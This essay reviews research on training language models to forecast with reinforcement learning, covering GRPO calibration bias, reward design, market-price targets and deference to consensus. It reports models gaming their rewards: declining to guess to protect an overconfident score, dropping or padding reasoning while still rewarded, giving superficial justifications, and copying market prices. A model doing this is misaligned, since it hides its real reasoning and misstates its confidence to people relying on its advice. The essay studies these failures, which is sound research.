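Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, first tested the effect on 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions, split into 20 categories that each had a hidden rate of Yes answers. A very simple model chose a probability between 1% and 99% for each category. With standard GRPO, it ended up at 1% for every category with a rate below one half and at 99% for every category with a rate above one half. Without the division, it settled close to the true rates. The expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies,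 was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it.

These questions contained no information except their category, so the base rate was the right forecast. The corrected algorithm learned it almost exactly. Outcome-based training can therefore teach base rates well, though this experiment didn't test whether a model would give enough weight to evidence about a particular case.

The second experiment trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on laboratory results. The model estimated the chance that suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. On genes not seen in training, its calibration error was 0.292 when the training algorithm divided by the standard deviation and 0.036 when it did not. Two other algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation did about as well, with errors of 0.038 and 0.040.

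In both experiments, the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50% hardly changed. It was 75% either way on the artificial questions, and 67% against 68% in the gene experiment. A developer who checked only that share would have missed the exaggeration, but it would matter to a client weighing an expensive decision, because 55% and 99% can justify very different plans.

Bereket and Leskovec used a logarithmic reward. They calculated that the Brier score would produce a similar bias, but did not train a model with it. *AlphaBet* tests this by training a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which searches for its own evidence. The experiment compared training with and without the division under each score, keeping the starting model, data and other settings the same. Many questions had several possible answers, so the Brier score summed the squared errors across each question's answers and ranged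 from 0 to 2.

| Training reward | Brier score with division | Brier score without division | Unusable forecasts with division | Unusable forecasts without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

Each version made 3,188 forecasts, and an unusable forecast received the worst possible score. In the Brier-trained pair, unusable forecasts could explain roughly half of the difference in scores, since each scored 2 while an ordinary forecast scored about 0.7. They can't explain the difference in the logarithmic pair, because both versions had nearly the same number of them. *AlphaBet* also compared each pair on only the forecasts that both versions completed properly, and the versions without the division still scored significantly better. The versions in each pair did not differ significantly in how often their top choice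 was correct.

The loss came mainly from poor calibration, while the models' ability to separate likelier from less likely outcomes held up better. With the division, the forecasts were more confident than their results justified. In theory, the division can flatten forecasts on questions with several answers, but here it sharpened them. This is good evidence that standard GRPO can teach models to exaggerate even when the reward is proper. If a model trained this way learned to hedge, that would need another explanation, except where the division had pushed an already low forecast lower.

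### From extreme forecasts to cautious ones

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* is an early comparison using real news questions. The researchers collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and chose a random forecast date for each, between the market's opening and its scheduled close. They gave the model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, each question and news headlines from before that date. This open model has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

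The test set contained 1,265 later questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. To avoid the bias from early resolution, the researchers kept only test questions that were due to close by the time they built the dataset. They also used another model to flag headlines that gave away later information, and removed questions nobody had traded on. The training questions did not get all of these checks, so they may have overrepresented events that happened before a deadline. A model trained on them could learn slightly high base rates for questions about whether something will happen by a deadline.

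The researchers trained four versions on the 10,000 questions. The first used standard GRPO, the second used GRPO without the division, and the third used ReMax, which also avoids the division and subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward. The fourth used direct preference optimization. The first three sampled fresh forecasts during training and earned a reward equal to the negative Brier score. An answer without a readable probability received the worst possible reward.

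These three versions were trained on each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes had caused severe overfitting. That is consistent with Lee and colleagues' warning about models that memorize outcomes. But Bereket and Leskovec trained their gene-prediction model on the same questions 15 times, and the version trained without the division remained well calibrated on new genes. The risk of overfitting may depend on how easily a model can recognize a repeated question.

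ReMax did best among the versions trained on 10,000 questions, with a Brier score of 0.199 and a calibration error of 0.067. The researchers then added 100,000 software-generated questions and combined seven forecasts from the resulting ReMax model. They compared this ensemble with the untrained model, OpenAI's o1 and the Polymarket price at the time of each forecast.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
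|---|---|---|
| Untrained 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without division, larger training set | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined, larger training set | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both trained models were significantly more accurate than the untrained one. The ReMax ensemble beat o1 by a small but statistically significant margin, while the GRPO version's lead over o1 was not significant. Neither came close to the market price's accuracy. ReMax's improvement from 0.199 to 0.190 followed both the extra questions and the use of seven forecasts instead of one, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

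With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were at or below 10% or at or above 90%, and many of these were exactly 0 or 1. One answer gave an outcome a probability of 1, with the caveat that the model might be missing something. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were in those ranges. That version sometimes mixed Chinese into its English or wrote gibberish, so for training on the larger set the researchers added penalties for both and for missing explanations. After that training, 13.1% of forecasts were in those ranges.

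The drop from 39.3% to 7.9% might be an overcorrection. A forecaster that rarely goes above 90% or below 10% might be hedging, or might be reading headlines that seldom justify more confidence. To tell which, we would need to know at least how often the untrained model's forecasts and Polymarket's prices were that extreme, and *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports neither. If about 8% of the untrained model's forecasts were also that extreme, the corrected training would have added no caution by this measure.

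If 30% of Polymarket prices on these questions were below 10% or above 90%, and the prices were well calibrated, the model's forecasts would be less sharp than the evidence available to traders could support. But traders could read more than headlines, so the difference might come from the model's more limited information rather than from how it reported its probabilities.

Training without the division produced a lower calibration error (0.054) than the untrained model had (0.089), which is some evidence that the model did not learn to hedge on every question. But if it forecast the base rate on only the unfamiliar questions, neither the calibration error nor the share of extreme forecasts would show that.

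A simulated trading test gives better evidence about deference to consensus. On every question, each model bought one share if its forecast was above the Polymarket price and bet against the event if its forecast was below. Each trade was charged one cent for fees and other costs. The ReMax ensemble made $52 on bets costing $433, the GRPO version without the division made $54 on $428, and o1 made $39. A model that only repeated accurate prices would have lost about a cent per trade.

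Outcome-based training therefore did not turn these models into copies of the market. The untrained model also made money in the simulation, but less than the trained ones, so training seems to have made a model's disagreements with the market more useful. Almost all of the ReMax ensemble's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the model bet against a very confident market, it did no better than chance.

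That last result is a reason for caution about seeking contrarian advice from such a model. An unprecedented proposal that almost nobody expects to succeed resembles a question with a market price close to zero, and the simulation showed no sign that the model forecast more accurately than the market on such questions. A forecaster may be right to defer to the market in these cases, as long as the near-zero price is based on good evidence.

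### When it is safer not to guess

A yes-or-no question gives the forecaster both possible answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models to supply their own answer and the probability that it is right. One example question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025 (the answer was Yulia Svyrydenko). This task is a little closer to strategic advice, where someone has to think of a course of action before anyone can judge it.

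The questions came from about 248,000 news articles published by five outlets between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions from each article. Another rejected unclear questions, chose the best from each article and removed wording that gave away the answer. This left 52,183 of about 745,000 candidate questions. A model trained on questions that still contained the giveaways became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for hints. Models trained on fully filtered questions needed about a third as much data and computing to match the performance of models trained on questions with only the giveaways removed.

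Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, using GRPO without the division. The models received passages from news articles published at least a month before the question resolved. The researchers chose open-ended questions partly because yes-or-no questions reward lucky guesses too often. A model that reasons poorly can still answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, but it will seldom guess a prime minister's name.

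A second language model judged whether each answer matched the true one. The researchers adapted the Brier score so that higher was better and a stated confidence of zero always scored 0. If a model states confidence q, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong answer loses q². Suppose the answer has a true chance c of being right. The expected score is then

2cq − q²

This is highest when q equals c, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. Its expected score is then c², which is tiny for an unlikely answer. An honest guess with a 5% chance of being right scores only 0.0025 on average, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence scores 0.

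| Reward | Correct answer at 5% confidence | Wrong answer at 5% confidence | "Unknown" at 0% | Average for an honest 5% guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Brier score alone | 0.0975 | −0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Accuracy plus Brier score | 1.0975 | −0.0025 | 0 | 0.0525 |

The Brier score favours an honest guess over "Unknown", but by so little that a model may hardly learn to prefer the guess. For an overconfident model, the incentive reverses. If a guess has a 5% chance of being right and the model claims 20%, its expected score is −0.02, which is worse than the score for "Unknown". In general, a non-answer beats any guess whose stated confidence is more than twice its true chance of being right. The model could score slightly better than "Unknown" by keeping the guess and lowering its confidence, but giving up the guess avoids nearly all of the loss.

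Adding a point for each correct answer raises the expected reward of the overconfident 5% guess to 0.03, so the model benefits from continuing to guess. The rare correct guess also earns more than eleven times as much as under the Brier score alone, so training reinforces it much more strongly. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it doesn't change the incentive to report confidence honestly. Rewarding accuracy alone would remove that incentive, because a correct answer would earn one point whether the model stated 5% or 95%.

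The experiments supported this reasoning. Chandak and colleagues found that rewarding accuracy alone harmed calibration, while rewarding only the Brier score reduced exploration on hard questions, so they combined the two rewards. An honest forecaster has no comparable reason to avoid answering a yes-or-no question, as long as a missing answer scores no better than a forecast of 50%.

Unwillingness to guess fits the definition of a record-optimizing habit quite well, because it protects an overconfident model's score but leaves a person who asked for possibilities with none. Chandak and colleagues argue that the most important questions often concern events that nobody has listed beforehand, such as a scientific breakthrough or a geopolitical shock. Advisers have a similar task when they look for options that a client has overlooked. But the experiments rewarded short factual answers, so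 they don't show whether a model that learned to answer "Unknown" would also suggest fewer strategies.

### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

A bonus for differing from the other answers in the group can fail to make answers more adventurous when a model is trained with GRPO. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines rewards of this kind. If one answer affects the rewards of the others, subtracting the group's mean reward changes what the model learns on average. Each answer then gets more credit when it lowers the rewards of the rest.

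An ordinary Brier reward doesn't have this problem, because once the outcome is known, a 70% forecast gets the same score whether the model's other forecasts were 20% or 90%. The same is true of the reward that combines accuracy with the Brier score.

A developer would create contest incentives by rewarding each forecast for how many others in its group it beat. The theory of Gao and colleagues implies that GRPO would amplify that reward by a factor of 4/3 in groups of four forecasts and 8/7 in groups of eight. Training would then favour whatever helps a forecast beat the others, which is often exaggeration.

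GRPO gives too little weight to a bonus for differences between answers. If the bonus depends on pairwise differences, it gets no weight in a group of two answers, a third of its proper weight in a group of four, and less than half in a group of any size. Gao and colleagues tested this on open-ended writing prompts. With two answers per prompt and a reward for both quality and difference, GRPO reduced the average number of distinct answers in ten attempts from 4.33 to 2.65. A corrected version, which credited each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, raised the number to 4.56.

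In another of their experiments, which is more relevant to consensus, they trained a model to reproduce the spread of answers that people in a given country gave to survey questions. With two samples per question, GRPO moved the model towards the most popular answer. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its samples gave the same answer. GRPO raised the model's squared error against the real distribution from 0.20 to 0.49, while the corrected algorithm reduced it to 0.08.

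These rewards were for survey answers rather than forecasts, and they didn't depend on outcomes. But a developer might use similar rewards to train an adviser to offer several strategies or represent several schools of expert opinion. Uncorrected GRPO could then narrow the adviser's range of answers, even though the developer had asked for variety. This narrowing would be separate from any habit the model learned by forecasting resolved questions.

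### Making the market price the target

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, training the small model and combining seven forecasts lowered its Brier score on the test questions by 0.025. Replacing the ensemble's forecasts with the Polymarket price would have lowered it by another 0.039. A developer judged only on the Brier score would therefore have good reason to train the model to reproduce the market price.

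In 2024, Halawi and colleagues made training targets by taking forecasts within 15 points of the crowd's and averaging them with it, so no target could be more than 7.5 points from the crowd. The outcome still decided the direction, because a forecast had to score better than the crowd to be used, and only one on the correct side could. If the crowd said 10% and the event happened, the highest possible target was 17.5%, however strong the evidence had been. This method predates the common use of outcome-based reinforcement learning in forecasting, but it shows how a precaution against overconfidence can also limit justified disagreement with the crowd.

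A market-price reward ignores the outcome and scores the forecast against the market price, for example with a penalty equal to the squared difference between the two. Suppose the price is 70% and the model has found evidence that supports 85%. If it says 85%, its penalty is 0.0225 whatever happens. An outcome-based Brier reward would instead encourage it to say 85%, because if that is the right probability, saying 70% would add 0.0225 to its average penalty.

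With this reward, the best forecast is the model's prediction of the market price. If traders regularly overestimate unlikely events, the model should learn to do the same. If they ignore a certain kind of evidence, using it earns the model no extra reward. The reward therefore directly teaches agreement with the consensus, even if the training algorithm has no flaws.

Prices do have a large advantage as training targets, because they are less noisy than single outcomes. Lee and colleagues list noisy outcomes and the scarcity of similar events as one of the main difficulties in training forecasters. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, its outcome, recorded as 1 or 0, has an average squared distance of 0.21 from the true probability. A price that is off by 5 percentage points has a squared distance of 0.0025, which is 84 times smaller.

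Whether that advantage lasts depends on how many comparable events there are. Suppose prices are always 5 points too high for one class of event. Until it has seen about 84 events, a model that learns the average outcome has a larger expected squared error than one that copies the prices. After that, its expected error is smaller, because the noise in the outcomes averages out while the bias in the prices remains. Some companies could find 84 similar product launches to learn from, but 84 American presidential elections would take more than three centuries.

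A model trained on market prices can in principle become more accurate than the market, but this is difficult. If the errors in prices are random, a model that learns from many prices can average them out, and it might then be more accurate than the price of a thinly traded question. It can't correct traders' consistent mistakes this way, and it may lack information that moved the price. The best trained model in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* was still well behind the market after learning from outcomes, so matching the market's accuracy would have been a large improvement for it.

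Lee and colleagues describe a more useful aim than copying prices, which is to match the accuracy of prediction markets and extend it to questions that have no market. A model that had learned how informed traders usually judge evidence could give a small company a reasonable first estimate on a question that nobody trades. The estimate would be valuable as an approximation of what traders would conclude, provided the company knew to read it that way.

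Nobody can check this imagined price, which is a problem for strategic advice. A model trained to predict prices might estimate how investors would regard an unusual plan, while the client believes it is estimating whether the plan would work. The two estimates will often be close. They are most likely to differ when the client knows something that investors do not, and a market-price reward gives the model no practice in using such knowledge to depart from the market price.

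A model trained on outcomes can also become dependent on the market price, because if it sees the price in its evidence, it can get a good Brier reward by repeating it. To get a better reward, it has to learn when to depart from the price, and the trading simulation suggests that such a model could do so mainly where the market was unsure. Withholding the price during training would make the model rely more on other evidence, although news articles may still report the odds or repeat the prevailing view.

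## Forecasters compared before and after training

A model that forecasts better after training may have become better informed, more cautious or closer to the consensus. The score alone doesn't distinguish these explanations, but other measurements can. A better-informed model should find articles that also help other forecasters, or get more out of the same articles. A more cautious model should give less extreme probabilities on the same evidence, and a more conformist one should end up closer to the market price or the crowd's median. Several teams published before-and-after comparisons in 2026, but few measured distance from the consensus, and all tested predictions rather than strategic advice.

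### How much of Mantic's score a constant forecast earns

Mantic's engineers tested their model on questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters, held in the second quarter of 2025. They report in a post for Thinking Machines that training raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models. They used a Brier reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the exaggeration that standard GRPO can cause should not have affected the result.

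A forecaster that answers 18.8% to every question scores 22.3, which is 58% of the untrained model's score and 49% of the trained model's. The untrained model beat this constant forecast by 16.3 points and the trained model beat it by 23.5, so training increased the lead by 44%.

Learning base rates could still explain much of the improvement. The constant forecast's score implies that about 23% of the test questions resolved Yes. Answering 35% to every question would score about 17.7, so switching to 18.8% would gain 4.6 points, well over half of the 7.2 that training added. If gpt-oss-120b initially overestimated how often events happen by their deadlines, training could have raised its score by lowering all its forecasts. That would improve its calibration on typical questions without helping a client whose case is exceptional. The average forecast before and after training would show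 whether this happened, but the post doesn't include it.

Another of Mantic's results counts against this explanation. The engineers trained a second copy of the model without the stored research or the tool that the main version used to construct its forecasts. It gained only 3 points and never reached the score the main version had before training. A model that sees only questions and outcomes can still learn how often events happen, so if base rates had been the main lesson, the second copy should have gained about as much as the main version. But the engineers removed the research and the tool together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The tool has the model describe several scenarios for when the event will next happen, then calculates the probability that it happens before the deadline, which may itself help a model apply base rates sensibly.

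Another problem is that some of Mantic's training questions came from after the test quarter. The model had not seen the test questions, but the research notes for an autumn question could mention what had happened in the spring. Mantic reports no control like the one Turtel and colleagues used, so part of the gain may come from knowledge about 2025.

### Distance from other models and from people

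Mantic's engineers also measured how far each model's forecasts were from those of Gemini 3 Pro, the best-scoring general model. Most leading models forecast much as Gemini did. The trained model and Grok 4 differed more but still scored well. The best average of five forecasts the engineers found used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Removing Grok 4 lowered the average's score the most, followed by removing the trained model.

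This is good evidence that training did not make gpt-oss-120b copy the answers that leading models give. A copy of Gemini would have added little to an average that included Gemini. But the Thinking Machines post doesn't report how far the model's forecasts were from the human crowd's, before or after training. The model could have moved away from Gemini and towards the crowd.

Hedging can also make a model useful in an average. Suppose the evidence supports 75%, the leading models overreact to the news and forecast 90%, and the trained model hedges at 65%. The average of the two forecasts is 77.5%, which is closer to 75% than either one. The trained model would look like a valuable independent forecaster because its hedging offsets their overreaction.

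*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) rewarded small models for matching Polymarket prices, which it used as the human consensus, and measured their agreement with those prices. On a scale where values nearer zero mean closer agreement, the smallest model improved from −1.66 to −0.42, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored −0.62. The training moved the forecasts towards the consensus they were rewarded for matching, but the comparison doesn't show whether they became more accurate about the events.

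Afifi and colleagues hid the market price while training their model and rewarded it according to how the questions resolved. In later tests, every model, trained or not, scored roughly as well as the crowd when it could look up the price. Hiding the price worsened the Brier score by about 0.04 for both the trained and the untrained version of their model. Training therefore doesn't seem to have changed how much the model benefited from seeing the price. This too compares only average scores, so the two versions could still defer to the price on different questions.

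The trading simulation in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* remains the most direct evidence that outcome training doesn't simply teach a model to repeat market prices. In the simulation, the models made a profit by trading when their forecasts differed from those prices.

### Swapping the evidence and the reader

*AlphaBet* comes closest to separating better information from better judgement. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Amazon trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 resolved Polymarket events. The model forecast the events on several dates, for a total of 3,965 combinations of event and date, and each time searched a news archive that contained nothing published after that date. Each forecast earned its own Brier reward based on the event's outcome.

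The researchers tested the model on 230 events from March to May 2026. On the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, giving every answer the same probability scored 0.771. Training improved the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of questions on which its top answer was right from 41.6% to 50.5%. On FutureX, another set of forecasting questions, its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.528.

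The trained model also came closer to the crowd's accuracy. On a logarithmic average, the crowd gave the correct answer about 2.1 times as much probability as the untrained model did, and 1.5 times as much as the trained model did. The model's forecasts may not have moved towards the crowd's, since two forecasters can have similar scores while disagreeing on many questions.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers saved the articles the trained and untrained versions found. They gave these articles to several models that could not search for more, and also had each model forecast from the question alone. The table gives the Brier scores (lower is better).

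| Model making the forecast | With the untrained model's articles | With the trained model's articles | With no articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| Untrained GLM-4.5-Air | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained GLM-4.5-Air | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

All four models forecast better, by 0.011 to 0.016, with the articles the trained model found. Two of them, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no part in the training, so the articles were more useful to other models too, not just to the one that chose them. Training narrowed the information gap a little.

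Training narrowed the reporting gap much more. Given the same articles, the trained version of GLM-4.5-Air scored about 0.06 better than the untrained version. When each version used its own articles, the trained one scored 0.074 better, and roughly four-fifths of that improvement came from making better forecasts with the same evidence.

More than half of the improvement in judgement appeared even without articles, where the trained model was ahead by 0.035, so it must have learned better default forecasts. Without articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 it would have scored by giving every answer the same probability. The trained model scored 0.765, about level with that baseline. Training seems to have taught the model useful caution, making it less confident when it had little information.

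The trained version of the model gained more from reading than the untrained version did. Compared with having no articles, the trained model's articles improved the trained version's score by 0.137 and the untrained version's by 0.115. If training had only strengthened the model's reliance on its default forecasts, the trained version should have gained less. Its larger gain is the best evidence among these comparisons that training on outcomes need not make a model neglect evidence in favour of base rates. But the gain is an average, and a model that ignored the evidence on a few very unusual questions could have produced almost the same numbers. Both versions also had instructions to start from a base rate before searching, so even a strong reliance on base rates would not necessarily come from training.

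### Training on several dates, or without searching

The researchers trained another version of GLM-4.5-Air on the same 1,028 events, but with only one forecast date for each. Its Brier score was 0.668, compared with 0.626 for the version trained on several dates. The difference was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event resolved and 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

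Training on several dates could discourage reliance on base rates. When the same event comes up in January and again in February, the type of event is unchanged, so the model can improve on the base rate only by using the new evidence and the time remaining. But this version also trained on nearly four times as many situations, and that variety might explain its advantage. Letting the model carry notes from one date to the next did not help further (it scored 0.630), perhaps because the training did not reward notes that improved later forecasts.

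For comparison, *AlphaBet* also trained GLM-4.5-Air using the method of Chandak and colleagues, which supplies news passages instead of having the model search for them. When this version had to do its own research, it made 8.3 search and reading calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its Brier score on the 230 test events was 0.765, worse than the untrained model's 0.731, although it improved on FutureX.

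Nothing in the reward favoured searching less. In training, the model forecast from evidence collected for it, and it apparently became too likely to forecast without collecting its own. Other explanations are possible, since the training questions asked for short written answers while the test supplied the options. Still, forecasting training made the model's research worse in a new setting, and thorough research is much of what a client wants from an adviser.

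### Does searching less mean relying on priors?

The model that Afifi and colleagues trained also searched less after training, but its forecasts improved. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, letting it search during training. Its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, and its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. It submitted a forecast on nearly every test question, up from 79%. Its Brier score also improved, with each missing forecast counted as 50%.

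After training, the model's average number of attempted web searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25, which Afifi and colleagues see as greater discipline. The trained model repeated fewer searches after getting empty or blocked results, and reasoned more from what it had found. Some of the dropped attempts would probably have returned nothing, because the software allowed only three searches per question and the untrained average suggests that the model often kept trying after reaching that limit. But the trained model's average means that it often left a permitted search unused.

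The calibration results make reliance on priors a serious alternative explanation. When the model could not search or see a market price, training still reduced its calibration error by 39%, from 0.170 to 0.103, compared with 31% when it could search. A model can therefore gain this much calibration just by adjusting its default forecasts. The researchers could have tested whether fewer searches meant worse evidence by giving both versions' articles to other models, as *AlphaBet* did, but they report no such test.

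The trained model scored 0.254 on the 265 test questions (lower is better), slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and further ahead of the three other commercial models tested. But without the market price, none of the models beat the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, while the crowd scored 0.189. Afifi and colleagues had deliberately made the test difficult by keeping only questions that the market priced between 10% and 90%.

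The Brier formula implies that any forecaster who scores above 0.25 would have done better by hedging more, for example by moving every forecast halfway to 50%. The trained model was therefore too confident on these questions overall. It might still have relied too much on base rates, because a forecast of 10% on an open question can be both overconfident and close to the base rate.

One published example shows how a reward can favour a less informed forecast. The question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The trained model started at 15%, citing the history of US-Iran relations, and had fallen to 8% by its third and last search. That search found an April article about current nuclear negotiations, and the model raised its forecast to 75%. It then noticed that the talks were going through mediators, while the question required Trump to attend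 in person, and it submitted 20%.

No meeting took place, so the forecast earned a Brier score of 0.04. If the model had skipped the last search and submitted 8%, it would have earned a better score of 0.0064 without knowing that the two countries were negotiating. Over many questions, a proper score should still reward the better-informed forecast.

The model also wrote that it "should be conservative" before settling on 20%. This was a reason not to go lower while negotiations continued, rather than a hedge towards the base rate.

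Levy observed more extreme caution when he trained small models on resolved questions from Metaculus and another forecasting site, Manifold. The models ended up answering 50% to everything, even though they could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. Levy attributes this to the noise in single outcomes. In a later note, he adds that using GRPO with division by the standard deviation weakens these results, though that division would usually push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Answering 50% is a poor way to protect a record if most questions resolve No, so this looks more like a failure to learn than a record-optimizing habit.

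### Confidence without an outcome reward

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that doesn't depend on outcomes. The researchers had examined 150 attempts by leading AI systems to research and forecast 30 live Polymarket questions. Attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without, so an outcome reward would have been a poor way to distinguish good reasoning from bad.

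A second model, GLM-5.2, graded the forecaster's searches, treatment of evidence, reasoning, probabilities and notes, without access to the outcomes. A serious fault, such as inventing a fact, set the reward to −1 however good the rest of the work was.

The experiment's grader did not reward the model for having a good record, so the experiment provides a comparison with outcome rewards but can't show what they teach. Chai and colleagues started with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and tested each version on 126 Polymarket questions. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.221. New software that let it summarize its findings and clear its working memory lowered the score to 0.193, and training it to imitate example research lowered it to 0.162. Reinforcement learning with the grader then lowered it to 0.147, compared with 0.134 for the market. The graded training contributed only 0.015 of the 0.074 total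 improvement.

Whether grading helped also depended on the set-up. Without the summaries or the imitation training, the same reinforcement learning algorithm reduced the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50% from 69.8% to 65.1%.

The best trained version was at least 90% confident in one side on 21% of the questions, and all 26 of those forecasts were right. Chai and colleagues describe the 21% share as comparable to the untrained model's and conclude that training had not made the model more cautious. The untrained model was over 80% confident on 42% of the questions but right on only 77% of those. The market was that confident on 45% of the questions and right on 95% of those. Training seems to have made the model better at choosing when to be confident.

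Twenty-six forecasts is a small sample, since a forecaster whose confident answers are right 95% of the time would get 26 in a row right about one time in four. The share of confident forecasts could also stay the same while the model becomes more confident on familiar questions and less confident on unfamiliar ones. Chai and colleagues compare the model's Brier score with the market's but don't report whether its individual forecasts moved towards market prices, so it is unclear whether the grader favored arguments that agreed with prevailing opinion.

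### Right answers with poor reasons

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, gave models a task closer to advice because it involved choosing between two options. Each question described a research goal and two methods, and the model had to predict which method had scored better on a public benchmark. The dataset contained 11,488 pairs of methods, mostly from research on language processing. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right method both before and after the researchers swapped the order, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

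The reward was +3 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, with up to one point added or subtracted for format. The model did not state a probability, so this training could not teach calibration, but it could show whether a model needs to reason to pick winners.

Before training, Qwen3-8B was right on 25.3% of the test pairs when it reasoned first. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 72.7%, above GPT-5's 61.1%. But partway through training, the model stopped writing any reasoning and was still rewarded for format and correct answers. When the researchers penalized answers shorter than 600 characters, it repeated three or four sentences before giving its choice.

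Next, they had the model imitate a small set of explanations from published papers before starting reinforcement learning. The model kept giving coherent reasons under one reinforcement learning algorithm, but its reasoning became shorter and superficial under another, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation. This second version often preferred a method for being "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Both versions were right on 71.35% of the pairs, so test accuracy did not reveal the difference.

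A forecaster that prefers the more recent method is using a base rate, since newer methods tend to beat older ones on benchmarks. Mule and colleagues found that most of their trained models did better on the easiest pairs when the newer method had won. They suggest this was partly because those pairs were unbalanced and partly because recent ideas are often stronger. Preferring newer methods can help screen hundreds of proposed experiments, but it is much less useful to someone deciding whether to back an old approach with special advantages in their situation.

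The version with the superficial reasons also did best on a separate set of 1,750 pairs built by other researchers, getting 67.5% right. It had evidently learned something that applied beyond its training data, even though its explanations were poor. An adviser trained this way might choose well but leave the client unable to judge whether its choice fits the case.

### When the evidence contradicts a confident consensus

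An adviser is especially valuable when nearly everyone is confident and wrong, but it also has to recognize the more common cases where the confident majority is right despite some striking evidence to the contrary. These experiments barely test forecasters in either case. Afifi and colleagues kept only questions priced between 10% and 90%. This made the questions a better test of research but excluded events that traders considered almost settled, where deference to the consensus would probably be strongest. Mantic's post and *AlphaBet* report averages that include many ordinary questions.

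Average scores probably wouldn't reveal a problem, since errors on a few unusual questions barely change them. Researchers would learn more by adding or removing a decisive piece of evidence and measuring how much the forecast changes, before and after training.

Such a test would also have to include misleading evidence, because a model that departs from the market may be credulous rather than independent. One of Levy's questions asked whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by 11 July 2025. A summary written by another model wrongly stated that it already had, and the trained model answered 100%, while the market price was 0.6%. The model had learned to imitate market prices but was not shown this one, so the example doesn't test deference directly. It does show that training on the consensus need not make a model sceptical of surprising claims.

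Most of these comparisons also used events that had already happened. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, most claims that AI forecasters match the best humans rely on such tests, and larger live tests have not reliably reproduced those results. Chai and colleagues did use live questions, but only a few hundred. If later information leaks into a test on past events, a model can seem bold and well informed because some of its evidence reveals the answer. The same model might stay much closer to the base rate or the consensus when the outcome is still unknown.

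## Deference and hedging in general models asked to forecast

A trained forecaster that stays close to the market price may have done so before it was trained to forecast. General models such as GPT-5 and Claude suggest how much models defer and hedge before that training. As far as outsiders know, none of the models discussed here was trained specifically to forecast. But developers rarely disclose which tasks they used for reinforcement learning, and these could have included resolved questions.

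### Forecasts made with the price in view

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, which asks many models live questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Every model receives the same news articles and the current prices. The table gives results for 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sport.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
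|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |

The models depended heavily on the prices. On a sample of 100 events, their average Brier score was nearly as good with prices alone as with prices and news together. But they did not simply copy the prices, since Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick were given the same material and their forecasts were still among the most different of any pair.

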